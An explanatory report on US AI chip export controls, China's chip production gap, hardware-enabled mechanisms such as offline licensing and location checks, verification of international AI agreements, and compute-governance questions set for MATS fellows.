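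The rule came out a few days after a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). He was under investigation over his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a businesswoman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between Nvidia and her company, Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are suspicions, and they don't yet show how many chips China has obtained. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

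### How far China is behind in making chips

Heim's argument depends on America keeping its lead in total compute, and estimates of chip production suggest that it will for several years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4%, falling to 2% in 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. IFP puts China's output at 1 to 2% of America's.

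The main obstacle is getting high-bandwidth memory, which the US barred China from buying in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also stop SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, from buying the best lithography machines.

These numbers understate what Chinese companies can use, because they leave out imported chips, older stock and rented capacity abroad. They are also better evidence for the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment than for those on finished chips. IFP's estimate assumes the equipment controls stay in place. Without limits on finished chips, though, Chinese companies could buy the chips they can't make.

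### Arguments against the controls

Many critics think the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking because customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. SMIC is trying to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have good reason to pursue a fully self-reliant chip industry.

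IFP replies that China would pursue this anyway, and that it can reserve part of the market for its own chipmakers whatever the US does. China's decision to block the H20 supports this. Huawei also can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American sales would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's sales. This reply is convincing for the next few years but may weaken later, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Heim accepts that Huawei will improve and that there is "no going back", but he expects the gap to remain large.

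Another criticism is that developers can work around a chip shortage. They can train more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, or use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months, even as the US tightened its controls. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China* maintains that American models are still better, but describes two Chinese models released in 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as seemingly close behind.

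Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is better for catching up than for taking the lead. American developers can also use efficient methods, and they gain more from them because they have more chips. Chinese companies still need chips to run the models they train. Heim can therefore say that he predicted a narrow gap between models. But a narrow gap makes the controls less useful for safety, because a lead of two or three months gives society very little time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, however many more chips the United States has.

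Other researchers think a lead at the frontier matters less than how widely a country uses AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made this case to the US Senate in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), and argued that China looks much weaker by this standard. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise compares the competition to a marathon. Heim largely agrees, and sees this as a reason for controls, since a country needs a lot of compute to use AI throughout its economy. But widespread use also requires skilled workers and companies willing to change how they operate, and chip controls have little effect on those.

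Heim also expected the shortage to limit China's influence abroad, but so far the evidence is against him. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society. OpenRouter's customers are a small and price-conscious part of the market. But many Chinese developers publish their trained models, which anyone abroad can run on American chips, so a chip shortage in China does little to limit the spread of those models.

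## Checking how chips are used, and the questions set for MATS fellows

An export licence covers the sale of a chip. After the sale, the US government has little control over where the chip goes or what its owner computes with it. A hardware-enabled mechanism could give the government more control. This is a function built into a chip or its firmware (the basic software that starts and controls the chip) that reports on or limits the chip's use.

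*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, including Heim, describes two such designs. They were meant to let the government exempt a fast chip from export controls if the chip itself prevented the uses that worried officials. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later made a similar proposal (CNAS, 2024). The Commerce Department would define a set of security features and exempt exported chips that had them from new restrictions, which would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop the features.

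### Offline licensing and the fixed set

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a small file that permits a limited amount of use. The authority that issues licences signs each file with a secret key. The chip contains a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. In outline, the process would work like this:

1. The owner sends the authority the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
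2. The authority checks who has the chip, then signs a licence for that chip alone, for example for 90 days of use.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The data centre doesn't have to be online, because someone can bring the file in on a memory stick.
4. The chip confirms the signature and counts down the permitted use.
5. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

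The chip must also keep a record of old licences, or the owner could reuse one. A smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out. The authority would never need to see the owner's code or data, but it would have to know who really had the chip. A smuggler with convincing paperwork could still get a renewal.

The fixed set lets chips in a preset group exchange data at full speed but slows any link to a chip outside the group. Training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a small group can't do it in a reasonable time. For example, a group of 256 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 31 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the California and New York laws begin to apply. The group could still run a finished model, since one copy needs only a few dozen chips.

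This would suit a government that mainly fears new and more dangerous models. It does much less to limit a country's total compute, and limiting that total is Heim's main reason for supporting export controls. A buyer with a thousand such groups of chips could serve about as many users as before. Reinforcement learning weakens the design further, because much of the work is generating answers, which separate groups can do with little communication between them.

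### Heim's cautions

Heim himself warned in 2024 against expecting too much of hardware-enabled mechanisms. One problem is that a chip can count its operations or confirm that it is running approved software, but neither shows whether the resulting model is dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a longer study that Heim also co-wrote, makes the same point about technical rules in general. Even perfect proof that a developer stayed below a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit made anyone safer.

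The mechanisms also need very strong security because the chip's owner may be the attacker, whereas most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The owner could be a government with its own laboratories, and it can keep the chip for as long as it likes.

Heim's other concern was time, since new chips take years to replace old ones. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the mechanism from today, older chips would provide 40% of the total after one year and 6% after three, even if none of them wore out. But the older chips could still train many large models. In January 2026 the total was equivalent to 15 million H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed is enough for about 460 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each lasting 90 days. The delay is therefore a bigger problem for a government that wants to prevent every dangerous training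 run than for one that wants to limit a rival's share of the world's compute.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check is simpler than either of the RAND designs. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

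*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such checks would allow better-targeted export controls and reduce the burden on chip owners, who could prove that they hadn't passed their chips on. The alternative is a blunter approach like the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to whole countries, such as Singapore and Malaysia.

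In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips within six months of becoming law. That December, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced in 2026 or how many customers use the software. Neither would stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because a location check would correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

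### Verifying an international agreement

Rival governments may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that the others are doing the same. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses three goals for an agreement to halt or limit AI development: tracking where the chips are, verifying that they aren't being used for large-scale training, and certifying the results of tests on models.

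Baker and colleagues cover a wider range of possible rules, such as a requirement to test whether a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before its developer releases it widely. They drew on existing research and interviewed 18 experts. They consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and they assume some governments will be determined to cheat.

They divide the problem into work that a developer declares and work that it hides. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer produced the model as it claims and that the test results are genuine. They must also confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that nobody has a secret data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of doing this, which they call layers:

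| Layer | What it would do | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record each chip's activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but governments may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
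| Analog sensors | Measure power use, for example, to see whether the declared work accounts for it | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Has precedents, but depends on how well staff can lie |
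| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer would also repeat parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. Suppose a developer divides the record of a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. An inspector who repeats 300 segments at random has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment, using 3% of the original compute. Judging whether a segment is false is difficult because identical software can give slightly different results on different chips, and a cheating developer might design code or data to pass the test.

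Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so the others would serve as backups. For now, a determined government could probably get round the three technical layers. Researchers still need to work out how to compare a finished chip with its published design, how to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and how to build server enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects and teams that try to break the proposed systems.

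The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but they aren't fully independent. If a government gave secret work to a few loyal employees, whistleblowing would be less likely, interviews would be less useful, and foreign spies would have fewer people to recruit. Satellite pictures are important to the argument that data centres are hard to hide, but here they are only a less robust supplement.

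In his *Day 2 Opening Remarks* at a May 2025 event, Heim described verification systems as a way to "trust math over people", but his own study suggests that an agreement signed today would have to rely mostly on people. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two reports are compatible because in both, success depends on work that governments have yet to do.

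Like other kinds of compute governance, verification risks leaking secrets and concentrating power, and better lie detectors could be abused. Baker and colleagues are particularly wary of mechanisms, such as offline licensing, that can also enforce rules. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### MATS and its compute questions

Some of this unfinished research has gone to fellows at MATS, a mentorship programme that places early-career AI safety researchers with established ones. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Each fellow joins a stream, where one or more mentors guide projects on a shared research agenda. MATS's *Summer 2026* calls that summer's programme the largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS counts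 631 alumni and says three-quarters of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

It is unclear whether Heim has ever led a MATS stream, and an early MATS list of winter 2026 mentors doesn't include him. But two of his co-authors, Tim Fist and Mauricio Baker, have set fellows questions that follow directly from their work with him.

Fist, of the Institute for Progress, wrote his questions for MATS fellows, which appear in MATS's *AI Governance & Strategy*, while President Biden's 2023 executive order was still in force. He asked whether cloud providers could reliably classify the computing jobs their customers run from the limited information they have. The proposal that providers should check developers' reports depends on their being able to do this. In a typical training run, the chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and data exchange for weeks, while inference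 rises and falls with demand. But Fist expected new hardware and algorithms to make any classifier less accurate, perhaps suddenly, and he asked fellows to plan for that. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make training harder to distinguish from inference, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do in inference. He also wanted methods that would work when a customer was trying to disguise a job.

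Another of Fist's questions is about "compute structuring", which means splitting a training run so that no part reaches the reporting threshold. He took the name from banking, where some customers split up large transactions after the United States required banks to report them. A developer could run the parts one after another or at the same time, using different accounts or providers. Fist suggested that providers report every job above a certain speed, however short, so that someone could add up parts run in sequence. For parts run at the same time, he suggested limiting the speed of connections between clusters enough to make splitting a run too expensive.

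He also asked how to give chips identities that nobody can fake. Without them, one chip could use another's offline licence or respond to a location check in its place. A registry of chips also needs such identities.

Janet Egan of CNAS asked fellows to measure training compute empirically. Governments base thresholds on this number, but companies and countries have no standard way to calculate it. Egan proposed estimating it from data about a cluster's hardware, then testing the method. This could replace the guess about how much of their peak speed the chips achieved. In a separate stream, described in MATS's *Janet Egan*, she proposed studying how much Chinese developers use AI chips through the cloud. The November 2026 rule also restricts this use, because it covers data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

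Baker's questions, in MATS's *Mauricio Baker*, are narrower and closer to engineering. One is how to verify a developer's claim about where a model's parameters are stored in a cluster's memory, when the inspector trusts the system software but not the developer. Without this check, a developer could give inspectors a harmless model to test while using the chips for a different one.

Baker also wants a detailed account of how a chip's power use relates to its utilisation, the share of its peak speed that goes into useful work on the model. The sensor layer depends on it. 16,000 H100s running for 70 days can do at most 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If an inspector's estimate of utilisation is wrong by ten percentage points, their estimate of the total is wrong by 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, almost enough to train a second model at the EU's threshold. In his third example, fellows would look for ways to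 detect code that wastes a great deal of computation without affecting the result, since a developer could use a wasteful declared job to hide spare capacity.

MATS also has a track on the security of computer systems. Fellows in one of its streams look for information that leaks from data-centre equipment such as power supplies and chillers. This information could help inspectors monitor compliance, but it could also help spies steal secrets.

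### Training spread over many sites

Two fellows, Jakub Kryś and Yashvardhan Sharma, wrote a paper with Egan on training outside a single data centre. The three distinguish distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of volunteers or other contributors supplies the chips. Policymakers often confuse the two.

Both are becoming easier because of algorithms that need less communication. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their adjustments to the model after every step. With the newer methods, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their results. For example, if a model has 405 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, and each step lasts ten seconds, sending a full set of adjustments after every step requires about 650 gigabits per second. Sending a set every 500 steps requires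 1.3 gigabits per second, which is close to what an ordinary business internet connection can provide.

Kryś and colleagues warn that distributed training makes compute structuring easier, could spread advanced capabilities to more people, and makes training runs harder to detect or shut down. It undermines Fist's idea of limiting connections between clusters, because a limit strict enough to stop these methods would also interfere with ordinary cloud services. The fixed set has the same weakness, since it relies on slow links to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together. Distributed training also makes it more important to find scattered collections of chips, which Baker and colleagues already list as a task.

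Export controls are less affected, because spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues agree that the controls remain relevant. They also see advantages in decentralised training, which could let people contribute private data without handing it over and could keep a few companies from controlling the most capable models.
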